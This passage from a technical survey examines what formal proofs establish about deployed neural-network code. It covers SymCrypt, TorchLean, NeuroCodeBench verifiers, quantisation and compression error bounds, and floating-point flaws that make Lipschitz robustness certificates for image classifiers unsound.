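A more complete example comes from cryptography. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs about the company's cryptographic library, which Windows and Azure use. The first release covers SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a key-exchange method that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Preview versions of Windows already run the verified code.

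The team first writes a specification in Lean that follows the official standard almost line by line. Lean can execute this specification, so the team also runs it on the standard's published test cases. A tool called Aeneas then translates the Rust code into Lean. Finally, the team proves that the translated code returns the same result as the specification for every valid input.

One function in ML-KEM, for example, takes an array of 256 16-bit integers and changes it in place. Aeneas translates this function into one that takes an array and returns another. It can do this because Rust's rules prevent any other part of the program from changing the array while the function runs, so the translation does not have to keep track of memory.

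The translation also keeps details that a hand-written model might hide. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) explain that each translated function can return a value, crash or run forever. For example, if a Rust function subtracts 3 from 2 using integers that cannot be negative, and overflow checks are on, the program crashes and the translated version records the failure. A hand-written model that uses Lean's natural numbers would return 0 and continue. In one of the paper's examples, a bound on a function's result needs the assumption that one height exceeds another, because the subtraction could otherwise fail.

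Some gaps remain. SymCrypt uses special processor instructions for speed, and Microsoft represents some of them with small Lean models that people have reviewed but not proved. The translator and the compiler are also trusted to be correct. Klaus and colleagues could not cover Rust code marked "unsafe", which bypasses some of the language's checks. They also used a second translator, Hax, and kept to simple functions because other researchers had found cases where its output behaved differently from the Rust code. When a tool could not handle a function, they sometimes rewrote the function in a simpler form, so people must judge whether the two versions match.

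This method is hard to apply to an attention routine on a GPU for two reasons. First, ML-KEM computes with integers modulo 3,329, so its code can match the specification exactly, while floating-point code can usually match real-number mathematics only approximately. Second, Aeneas works on safe Rust, but engineers write most GPU kernels in other languages, such as CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++.

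### TorchLean: one graph, several kinds of number

TorchLean uses a single definition for the verified network and the executed one to try to close the gap between them. A user writes the network in Lean with commands modelled on PyTorch's, and TorchLean turns it into a graph. Each node has an operation name, such as softmax, and an output shape. Lean rejects networks whose shapes do not fit, and a user must explicitly state when to add a bias to every row.

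The definition of each operation leaves the kind of number open, so TorchLean can evaluate the same graph on single inputs or on intervals, as the first section did by hand for its example layer. George and colleagues list seven kinds of arithmetic, with different levels of trust:

| Arithmetic | Purpose | Level of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Stating theorems, including those about gradients | Exact, within Lean's logic |
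| Intervals and linear bounds | Bounding outputs over a region | Lean proofs cover the rules for some operations |
| Real numbers with rounding after each step | Theorems about rounding error | Within Lean's logic, but without infinities or "not a number" |
| `IEEE32Exec`, a bit-by-bit definition of float32 | Running float32 programs inside Lean | Defined in Lean, but its match with real hardware is an assumption |
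| Arb/FLINT, an outside library | Tight bounds on functions such as eˣ | Trusted |
| Lean's built-in float32 | Fast execution | Trusted or tested, because Lean's logic does not define it |
| CUDA routines | Execution on a GPU | Assumed or tested to agree with the definitions |

Lean proofs connect some of these rows. For basic arithmetic, `IEEE32Exec` gives the same result as exact arithmetic followed by rounding, as long as nothing overflows. A theorem about rounding error therefore also covers a float32 program that runs inside Lean. No proof connects `IEEE32Exec` to an actual chip. A theorem about deployed code has to assume that the chip matches `IEEE32Exec`, and the assumption must specify details such as the rounding mode and the order of additions.

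The bit-by-bit arithmetic is also slow. When George and colleagues searched for weaknesses in a small network that controls a physical system, part of the search took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with `IEEE32Exec`, roughly 80,000 times as long.

George and colleagues prove that a program's graph gives the same results as its source for a restricted class of programs, but they have no such proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs. The graph also cannot contain loops or branches that depend on the data, so a programmer has to write out a repeated step a fixed number of times. When a network comes from PyTorch or ONNX, the import step needs its own check.

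### FlashAttention and the GPU

FlashAttention is a fast way to compute attention on a GPU. It processes the tokens in blocks and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full table of attention weights. It subtracts the highest score so far from every score to avoid very large numbers.

The two-token example shows how this works if each block holds one token. After the first token, the highest score is 2, the total weight is 1 and the weighted sum of the values is 10. The second token's score is lower by 1, so it adds e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 to the total weight and 0.368 × 20 ≈ 7.36 to the weighted sum. Dividing 17.36 by 1.368 gives 12.69, the same answer as before. If a later token had a higher score, the program would scale down the total weight and the weighted sum before adding that token's terms.

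TorchLean includes a theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention. In simplified form, the version that George and colleagues print looks like this:

```lean
def flash (blocks : BlockSizes) (x : Inputs) := attention x

theorem flash_eq (blocks : BlockSizes) (x : Inputs) :
    flash blocks x = attention x := rfl
```

The first line defines `flash` as ordinary attention and ignores the block sizes. The theorem is then true by definition, and `rfl` proves it because both sides are the same once Lean unfolds the definition. This proof does not involve the running totals. A theorem about the algorithm would have to define the block-by-block calculation and show that it always gives the same answer as ordinary attention.

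George and colleagues' theorem is meant to let TorchLean replace the separate steps of attention in a graph with a single operation, provided that both use the same mask convention. They state clearly that it does not verify any CUDA program, but someone who reads only "FlashAttention equals ordinary attention" could easily mistake the theorem for a result about the GPU kernel.

TorchLean calls CUDA routines through declarations that give Lean a routine's name and type but not its code. Before a call, TorchLean can check properties such as the shapes and number formats of the inputs, but these checks don't establish that the routine computes the right result. George and colleagues address that by testing.

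To apply a TorchLean theorem to a GPU run, a reviewer needs evidence for three further claims:

- The network on the GPU has the same weights, operations, masks and preprocessing as the graph.
- Each GPU routine agrees with the definition of its operation, within a stated tolerance.
- The total error is too small to affect the conclusion.

Suppose a theorem guarantees that the correct class of an image scores at least 0.01 higher than any other in real arithmetic. If the GPU changes each score by at most 0.004, the gap shrinks by at most 0.008, so the prediction stays the same. If the GPU can change each score by 0.006, the gap could shrink by 0.012, which is enough to change the prediction. If a company serves the network with a different engine, tests of TorchLean's CUDA routines provide no evidence about that engine.

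### Certificates for two image classifiers

George and colleagues use "proved" for Lean theorems and "checked" for results that a Lean program has recomputed. Their experiments on image classifiers fall under "checked".

The 30 problems mentioned in the first section use handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. TorchLean settled six, while an outside solver settled 13 on either an ordinary processor or a GPU. When TorchLean used settings that the solver had optimised, its running time fell from 22.6 to 14.2 seconds, but it still settled only six. The solver's other results do not count as checked, because Lean has not recomputed them. Problems were left unsettled because the bounds were too wide to decide them, which does not mean that the network is unsafe.

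The six checked results also depend on trusted parts. A Python script converted each ONNX file into a form TorchLean could read, and the Lean program used ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers. Rounding can make a bound computed this way slightly too narrow. The experiment tested the interface between the tools and was not meant to certify a float32 deployment.

The second experiment used a simpler classifier, with a single linear layer, to recognise digits in 8 × 8 pixel images. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of the 360, the Lean program confirmed that no change of up to 0.02 in each pixel value could alter the prediction. In a linear layer, such a change moves a class score by at most 0.02 times the sum of the absolute values of that class's weights. The prediction cannot change if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score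 of every other class. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds on average.

### Software verifiers on C code

Another option is to skip the separate formal model and analyse the program itself. Software verifiers automatically search for inputs that make a program violate a stated condition, or try to prove that none exist. They can model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, so they can detect errors that a proof about real numbers misses.

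Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). In real arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In float32, however, the input 15 gives 0.9375, and the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. When the program adds 1 to the second input, the sum lies halfway between two float32 values and rounds up, so the denominator is slightly too large and the result is too small.

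Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs, to test how well software verifiers handle such code. The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each comes with a property to check, which holds for 450 programs and fails for 462. For many of the small programs, the researchers found the right answer by trying every possible float32 input. They built others so that the answer was known in advance.

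They then ran eight verifiers, mostly in their 2024 versions, with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Missed faults | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
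| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

A false alarm wastes time on a fault that does not exist. A missed fault is worse, because the verifier labels a faulty program as safe. Some correct answers may be luck, since a random guess would be right about half the time. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, the best of the tools that made no errors, although they say they did not change it for the study.

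On average, the verifiers answered correctly for 42% of the single-layer programs, but for less than 10% in every category of complete networks. One category contains 296 programs with networks trained for control tasks, such as docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other seven tools solved none. These networks are small, while the best verifiers that work with real numbers can handle networks with more than a million neurons.

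Mathematical functions such as eˣ caused many of the errors, because a verifier may not have the C library's code for computing them. The researchers added the source code of a widely used library to the 180 programs that call such functions. CBMC then gave 57 answers instead of 169, but almost all of its wrong answers disappeared. The same change made CPAChecker and PeSCo answer more often, but most of their answers were wrong.

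Results also vary between versions of a tool. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on this collection because of a bug in one of its proof methods, which nobody noticed until an earlier edition of the benchmark came out. The 2024 version gave none. The 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114. A claim based on a software verifier should therefore name the exact version and settings, and the source code of any mathematical functions the program uses.

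## Quantisation and compression bounds: from one matrix to a whole network

Many claims about quantised networks rest on one short calculation. Suppose a component f has Lipschitz constant L, and the program rounds each of its d inputs to a grid with step s before f uses them. Rounding moves each input by at most s/2. The length of the whole change is the square root of a sum of d squares, none larger than (s/2)², so it is at most (s/2)√d. The component can stretch this change by a factor of at most L. If x̂ is the rounded version of x, then

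‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · (s/2) · √d.

With d = 128, s = 0.02 and L = 3, the bound is 3 × 0.01 × 11.31, or about 0.34.

The output error could reach 0.34 only if every input lay exactly halfway between two grid values and the errors lined up with the direction that f stretches most. If each error is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, its mean square is s²/12. The bound on the root-mean-square output error is then 0.34/√3, or about 0.20. That figure describes an average, so it cannot replace 0.34 in a guarantee about every input.

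The calculation fails if even one input falls outside the range of the storage format. A signed 8-bit format with a step of 0.02 and a zero point of 0 covers −2.56 to 2.54. If one of the 128 inputs is 3.54, the program stores 2.54, an error of 1 instead of at most 0.01. The tightest bound the same argument can now give on the output error is about 3.02, nearly nine times the original bound.

The constant and the input error must also use the same measure of length. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses root-mean-square size, which is ordinary length divided by √d. Under this measure the rounding error is at most s/2, without the factor √d, but the constants change too. For example, a matrix that maps 768 numbers to 3,072 with a constant of 1 in root-mean-square size has a spectral norm of 2, so using 1 in the formula above gives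 half the correct bound.

### Why the quantiser has no Lipschitz constant

The L in this calculation belongs to f. The quantiser has no such constant, however fine the grid. As the first section showed, two inputs on either side of a rounding threshold can be arbitrarily close and still land a whole step apart. What does hold for a quantiser q, as long as nothing leaves the range, is

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ |x − y| + s.

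This follows because x and y each move by at most s/2. The extra s remains however close x and y are.

The error after quantisation is therefore bounded, but the quantiser is not Lipschitz. A formal statement that assumes a Lipschitz constant for rounding on the real numbers establishes nothing about any quantiser, because no such constant exists.

The distinction also matters when engineers compare two programs. Suppose they compute almost identical inputs for f, but all 128 values lie next to a rounding threshold and the programs round them in opposite directions. Each output is within 0.34 of what f would return without rounding, yet the two outputs can be about 0.68 apart. A test that requires nearly identical outputs from nearly identical inputs would fail, even though both programs satisfy the bound.

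### Changing the weights of one matrix

Compression also changes the weights, either by rounding them or by setting small ones to zero, which engineers call pruning. If Ŵ is the compressed version of W, the error on an input x is Wx − Ŵx = (W − Ŵ)x. By the definition of the spectral norm,

‖Wx − Ŵx‖ ≤ ‖W − Ŵ‖ · ‖x‖.

For example, let W have the rows (3, 0.1) and (0.2, 2), and suppose pruning removes the two small weights. The removed part has the rows (0, 0.1) and (0.2, 0), with spectral norm 0.2. The input (3, 4) has length 5, so the bound is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The actual error is (0.4, 0.6), which has length 0.72. The input (5, 0) also has length 5 and gives an error of length exactly 1, so no smaller bound would cover every input of length 5.

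For rounded weights, the step size alone gives a much cruder bound. In a 128 × 128 matrix with a step of 0.02, each weight changes by at most 0.01. The spectral norm of the change can reach 1.28 if every weight changes by the full 0.01 in the same direction, but it is usually near 0.13 if the errors are independent and evenly spread. A project that has both the original and rounded matrices can therefore get a better bound from their difference, if its program computes a true upper bound on the spectral norm and not just an estimate.

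When the program rounds both the weights and the input, the two errors add:

‖Wx − Ŵx̂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x̂‖ + ‖W − Ŵ‖ · ‖x̂‖.

The first term is the input error multiplied by the original matrix. The second is the new error from the changed weights. In a deep network, every layer after the first receives an input that already contains errors, so the same sum appears at each layer.

### Adding up the errors over many layers

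Let layer i of the original network have Lipschitz constant Kᵢ, and let compression add an error of at most εᵢ to its output. If the error arriving at the layer is at most e, the error leaving it is at most Kᵢe + εᵢ. Applying this rule to L layers in turn gives

total error ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · Kᵢ₊₁ · Kᵢ₊₂ ⋯ K_L.

If each of three layers has a constant of 2 and introduces a new error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. The first layer's error contributes 0.4 of the 0.7 because each of the two later layers can double it.

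The values of εᵢ have to hold for the inputs that each layer receives in the compressed network. A common shortcut is to measure each compressed layer on the inputs it would receive in the original network, which are different. This is valid only if the constants Kᵢ then describe the compressed layers.

The summed bound is sometimes close to the actual error. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example in which each of D layers adds 1/D to a number that starts at 0, so the exact result is 1. Suppose the program rounds the number to the nearest multiple of 0.1 after every layer. With 10 layers, each addition is a whole step and the result is correct. With 25 layers, each addition is 0.04, which is less than half a step, so the program rounds the number back to 0 every time and the final error is 1. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a rounding error of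 at most 0.05, so the formula gives a bound of 1.25 for the 25 layers.

Soltanalian's remedy is to save what each rounding discards and add it to the next update. In the example, the first update of 0.04 rounds to 0 and leaves 0.04. Adding that to the next update gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1 and leaves −0.02. After 25 layers the total is exactly 1. Lean has checked that the original program gets stuck and that the saved remainders account exactly for the difference. The remainder must be stored at higher precision.

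### Why products of constants become vacuous

For most deep networks, the formula gives a number far too large to use. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined Lipschitz constant is 1. Each layer alone has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. After ten such pairs, the product is 1,048,576, while the true constant is still 1.

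Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add the output of each block to its input. Newhouse and colleagues point out that this can double the constant at every layer even if the block's own constant is 1. Doubling at each of 32 layers would multiply the constant by about 4.3 billion.

They trained transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting the size of the weight matrices. They also replaced the plain sum of input and block output with a weighted average, removed the usual normalisation layers, and kept the activations (the numbers passed between layers) within known limits so that attention would have a Lipschitz constant. The table compares three of their models with a standard one. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly.

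| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The third model matched the standard one only after training on four times as many tokens. Its bound allows a change of 0.01 in the input to change the output by up to 10²⁶², yet no activation exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. The bound is true but too loose to be useful, and checking it with a proof assistant would not change that.

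Small networks can have much lower bounds. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. A reviewer should therefore ask for the final number, since knowing that a bound exists reveals little about its size.

### A study of compressed transformers

Because worst-case products are so large, researchers often replace them with measurements. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, combine such measurements with twelve theorems checked in Lean. None of the proofs contains `sorry`. Their central theorem is the bound for one pruned matrix, which in simplified form reads:

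```lean
theorem pruning_bound (f kept removed : E →L[ℝ] F)
    (h : f = kept + removed) (x : E) :
    ‖f x - kept x‖ ≤ ‖removed‖ * ‖x‖
```

The notation `E →L[ℝ] F` restricts the theorem to continuous linear maps, so it covers matrix multiplication but not softmax, normalisation or activation functions. Basu and colleagues state this limit clearly and present it as an advantage, because the theorem applies to any architecture that multiplies by matrices.

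Other theorems on the list have names that suggest results about deep networks, but their formal statements are inequalities between ordinary numbers. Comparing the two shows how much of the argument Lean has checked:

| Topic | What Lean checked | What the argument also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning one matrix | The bound above, for linear maps in exact arithmetic | The stored weights must match, and rounding needs an allowance |
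| Total error of n layers | A sum of n numbers is at most n times the largest | The layers' errors must simply add up |
| Errors that shrink by a factor ρ per layer | c(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ) ≤ c/(1 − ρ) | The layers must really shrink errors in this way |
| Signal growing faster than error | (β/α)² < 1 when β is less than α | Measurements of the growth of the error (β) and the signal (α) |
| Errors passed from layer to layer | The formula for two layers | A written extension to more layers, and values for the constants |

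The last row is the formula from earlier in this section. Basu and colleagues say that Lean has checked the two-layer case and that the general case follows by induction. With true Lipschitz constants, the induction is routine, so the missing Lean proof is a small gap.

The values used for the constants are a much larger gap. Basu and colleagues set Kᵢ to the size of a layer's output divided by the size of its input, measured while the model processes text. A Lipschitz constant compares the *change* in the output with the *change* in the input, which can be very different. Consider the layer

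h(x) = 10 + 5(x − 10).

At x = 10 the output is also 10, so the measured ratio is 1. If an earlier error changes the input to 10.1, the output becomes 10.5, so the error grows from 0.1 to 0.5. After three such layers the error is 12.5. The formula with measured ratios predicts that the error stays at 0.1, since the measured ratio is 1 at every layer.

The same thing can happen without the constant term. A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 5 and leaves the second unchanged sends (0, 1) to itself, so the ratio is 1, but it multiplies any error in the first coordinate by 5. The ratio can also be too high. The layer 100 + 0.1(x − 10) has a ratio of 10 at x = 10, although it divides errors by 10.

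Basu and colleagues give this warning themselves, calling the ratio "not a true Lipschitz constant" and the resulting estimate a diagnostic, not a worst-case guarantee. For models with up to 7 billion parameters, the product of the ratios stays below 530 and varies by less than 4% between inputs, and the estimated total error is roughly 1 to 17. They contrast this product with worst-case products, which typically far exceed 10¹⁰, and conclude that the connections that add each block's input to its output tighten the error bounds. That conclusion does not follow, because the two products measure different things. For the three layers above, the ratios multiply to 1 and the Lipschitz constants multiply to 125, and 125 is the correct factor.

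Basu and colleagues also measure directly how each layer changes errors. They disturb the input slightly and compute the relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the size of the signal, before and after each layer. They define ρ as the squared relative error after the layer divided by the squared relative error before it. A value below 1 means that the relative error shrinks, but the error itself may still grow. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, ρ is 0.25 because the error becomes about 5.5 times as large while the signal becomes about 11 times as large.

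This measurement addresses the question more directly than the ratio of sizes does, but it covers only the disturbances and texts that the researchers tried. It also does not reliably predict how much compression degrades a model. The next table shows how much perplexity increased when they removed half the weights with a simple pruning rule. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a larger increase is worse.

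| Model | Steps between layers where relative error shrank | Largest ρ | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 | 120 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 | 122 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 23 | 1.11 | 3 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 | 42,922 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that shrinking errors are necessary but not sufficient for a model to tolerate compression. The table supports "not sufficient" but not "necessary". In GPT-2 Small, the relative error shrank at every step, yet the model still did badly. Qwen3.5-2B degraded least, although its relative error failed to shrink at 10 of its 23 steps. Basu and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to their width and redundancy.

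A bound for one matrix is also a poor guide to the quality of the whole model. Under one severe compression setting, changing one matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 Small raised perplexity from 23 to 459,927. The same change to the corresponding matrix in the fourth layer raised it to only 42.4. The theorem holds in both cases and, as expected, Basu and colleagues found no violations when they checked it during their runs. But the theorem bounds the length of a vector, which does not determine how much worse the model's predictions become.

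The measurements are still useful for choosing which layers to delete. Ranking layers by how close ρ is to 1 gave 1.6 times lower perplexity than an established method when eight layers were removed, and deletion made LLaMA-2-7B run 1.22 times as fast. These results come from experiments, so calling the compressed model "formally verified" would wrongly attribute them to the Lean proofs.

### Correcting the errors of earlier layers

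The bounds so far treat each layer's error as fixed. A quantisation program can also try to undo earlier errors as it works through the network. Before rounding a layer's weights, it runs sample texts, the calibration data, through the layers already quantised. It then adjusts the weights to bring the layer's output on this data closer to the original network's output. Guo studies when this correction is certain to help.

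Existing error bounds do not answer that question. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025), for instance, proves layer-by-layer bounds for two quantisation algorithms, OPTQ and Qronos. As Guo notes, such results do not establish which of two methods has the smaller actual error, since the method with the smaller upper bound can still have the larger error.

Correction can increase the error even in a network with just two weights. Suppose both weights and the input are 1, so the correct output is 1, and rounding adds 0.1 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Without correction, the output is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, an error of 0.01. With full correction, the program first changes the second weight to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 to cancel the error in the first. Rounding then lowers it to 0.809, and the output is 1.1 × 0.809 ≈ 0.89. The error grows to 0.11 because the two rounding errors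 had almost cancelled and the correction removed only one of them. If both rounding errors are +0.1, correction reduces the error from 0.21 to 0.11.

This example refutes a published guarantee for a method called Quantization Error Propagation. The guarantee was that correction never increases the error bound, whatever the rounding errors are. Guo traces the mistake to a step justified "by the triangle inequality". That step goes from the fact that correction shrinks one part of a difference to the claim that the whole difference shrinks, which doesn't follow. For example, reducing the first number in 5 − 5 to 3 changes the result from 0 to −2, which is larger in magnitude.

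A guarantee is possible if the rounding errors cannot systematically cancel. Guo's theorem from the second section, that correction then never increases the mean-square output error, holds for networks of any depth under these conditions:

- **The network is linear.** It has no ReLU or other activation function.
- **Rounding errors average zero**, even given everything that happened in earlier layers.
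- **The spread of the errors follows the same fixed rule** with and without correction.
- **The strength of each correction is fixed in advance**, between 0 (none) and 1 (full).
- **The calibration data is varied enough** for the program to compute the correction, which requires inverting a matrix at each corrected layer.

Dithered rounding, which uses random offsets, meets the conditions on the errors if the grid is unbounded. In the two-weight network, with an error variance of 0.01 for each weight, the mean-square output error is 0.0201 without correction and 0.0101 with full correction. The benefit can grow with depth. In one family of random linear networks with very fine rounding, full correction leaves little more than the last layer's error, which reduces the mean-square error of a 64-layer network by a factor of about 64 on average.

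Real networks break several of these conditions, and Guo shows that the guarantee can then fail:

- **Activation functions.** In a two-layer ReLU network whose correct output is 0, correction raises the mean-square error from 0.0056 to 0.0082. ReLU discards negative noise and keeps positive noise, so errors no longer average zero. Another example fails even though no ReLU switches between zero and positive, because the correction moves error from samples where a unit is off to one where it is on.
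- **A limited set of values.** Suppose each weight must be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the original weights are 1.4, 2 and 0.72, so the correct output for an input of 1 is 2.016. Ordinary rounding chooses 1, 2 and 1, which gives 2. Correction chooses 1, 3 and 1, which gives 3.
- **Clipping.** In an example with the same four values and a weight of 4, full correction raises the mean-square error from 0.625 to 1.375.

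For ReLU networks, Guo also proves an upper bound on the harm that correction can do, provided that rounding never switches a unit on or off. Nobody has shown that trained networks meet this condition. The Lean project covers several of the counterexamples, including the two-weight network, but only some of the algebra behind this bound.

Correction can still help in practice despite these failures. Guo quantised two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, to 4 bits and evaluated each on two texts with three samples of calibration data. Half-strength correction gave lower perplexity than no correction in all twelve combinations. On encyclopaedia text, for example, average perplexity fell from 12.64 to 12.32 for Qwen3-8B and from 8.26 to 8.03 for Llama-3-8B.

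None of these experiments meets the theorems' conditions, as Guo points out, so the theorems do not explain the improvement or guarantee it for another model. The theorems also apply only to the calibration data. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, half-strength correction reduced the error on the calibration text for every matrix that had an inherited error to correct. On other text, it increased the error of up to 12 of the model's 48 matrices.

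## Lipschitz certificates under floating-point arithmetic

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the highest-scoring class. An input is robust within Euclidean distance ε if every input at most ε away gets the same prediction. Lipschitz constants offer a way to certify this with little computation.

Take the winning score minus the score of some other class, and call the difference the lead (most papers call it the margin). If L is a Lipschitz constant of the lead, moving the input by at most ε lowers the lead by at most L·ε. The prediction therefore cannot change if, for every other class,

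lead > L · ε.

To find L, a certifier multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers except the last, then multiplies by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final weight matrix. Suppose the example layer from the first section, with spectral norm 3, feeds a final layer with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rows differ by (1, −1), which has length √2, so L is 3√2 ≈ 4.24. The input (1, 1) gives scores of 0 and 3, a lead of 3, so the certificate covers any ε below 3/4.24 ≈ 0.71. The prediction actually holds up to a distance of about 1.34, nearly twice as far.

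The argument holds for exact real arithmetic, but the network rounds when it computes its scores, and the certifier may compute L inaccurately. Either error can produce a certificate for an input that is not robust.

### Computing a constant that is large enough

A certifier needs an upper bound on each spectral norm, because a constant that is too small makes the check too easy to pass. Power iteration, a common way to compute the spectral norm of a matrix M, approaches the true value from below. It starts with a vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, which turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, which can never exceed the spectral norm because that norm is the largest such ratio.

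Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Finally, it takes one square root for each replacement to undo the squaring.

Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that its spectral norm is 1.618 and MᵀM has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Starting from (1, 0), one step of power iteration gives the vector (1, 1). M sends this to (2, 1), so the estimate is √5/√2 ≈ 1.581. One step of Gram iteration gives a Frobenius norm of √7 ≈ 2.646, whose square root is 1.627. Now suppose that 1.618 is also the smallest constant of the lead, that the lead is 0.160 and that ε is 0.1:

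| Constant | L·ε | Result for a lead of 0.160 |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration: 1.581 | 0.1581 | Certified |
| Exact: 1.618 | 0.1618 | Not certified |
| Gram iteration: 1.627 | 0.1627 | Not certified |

The first result is wrong. If the lead falls at its fastest rate, a move of 0.1 lowers it by 0.1618 to −0.0018, and the other class wins. A second step of power iteration gives an estimate of 1.6172, which is high enough to reject this input but would still wrongly certify one with a lead of 0.16175. An unlucky starting vector can make the error larger. For the example layer's matrix, whose norm is 3, starting from (1, −1) gives an estimate of 1 at every step.

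These errors come from the method and would occur even in exact arithmetic. Rounding and programming mistakes can add to them, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found when they examined GloRo, an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. They report three faults:

- **A safeguard against division by zero.** GloRo added 10⁻⁹ to the length of each vector before dividing by it, which distorts the result when weights are small. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, it computed a constant of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶.
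- **Ties.** GloRo certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every ε, although a tie lies exactly on the boundary between classes.
- **Rounding to zero.** For a network with extremely small weights, GloRo computed constants of 0 and certified every input.

To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier while barely changing its true Lipschitz constants. GloRo then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, the researchers found a change within that distance that altered the prediction.

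They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The replacement uses Gram iteration and computes with exact fractions. Dafny has verified the program itself against its specification. The proof takes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two standard facts about matrix norms as axioms.

Using upper bounds barely reduced the share of images certified. On a digit classifier at ε = 0.3, the new program certified 95.74% of test images and GloRo 95.76%, while attacks showed that no more than 97.46% could be robust. But computing the constants was slow, taking about 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a classifier of small colour photographs. The program also covers only ReLU networks without biases. Most importantly here, its specification describes a network that computes with real numbers, which Tobler and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

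The problem can also begin during training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for such certificates, points to LipNeXt, which saves time by enforcing the limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant in reduced precision. The constant's validity then depends on the arithmetic used in training as well as on the certifier.

### False certificates from rounding in the network

Researchers first exploited rounding in the network against a different kind of tool. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier. Such a verifier aims either to prove robustness or to return a counterexample, and it has no safety margin. Jia and Rinard darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust, took nearly misclassified images within the permitted distance, and made tiny random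 changes to their pixels. They tried 32 images from each of two collections on five PyTorch convolution routines and found false claims in 82 of the 320 cases. On the collection of colour photographs, the number of false claims ranged from six to 25, depending on the routine.

CROWN, a more conservative verifier that relies on looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the same darkened digits, so it made no false claims about them. When Jia and Rinard chose the network as well as the input, however, they produced false claims from CROWN for all five routines. They also reject the remedy of verifying a network at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the verifier's error is smaller than the difference.

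Lipschitz certificates are conservative too, since a single L has to cover every input. Murray tested whether this is enough to offset rounding errors, using the verified certifier and the three image classifiers from the work with Tobler and Syeda. Murray searched for a certified input x and a second input x′ within ε of x that the floating-point network classifies differently. The search finds a point x′ on the boundary between two classes, where rounding determines the prediction, and then moves away from x′ to find the most distant x that the certifier still accepts.

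The search succeeded on all three networks in float16, float32 and float64. Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each network and format, and confirmed each one with exact fractions. The radii are far too small to matter for images in float32 and much smaller still in float64, but some in float16 are large enough to matter.

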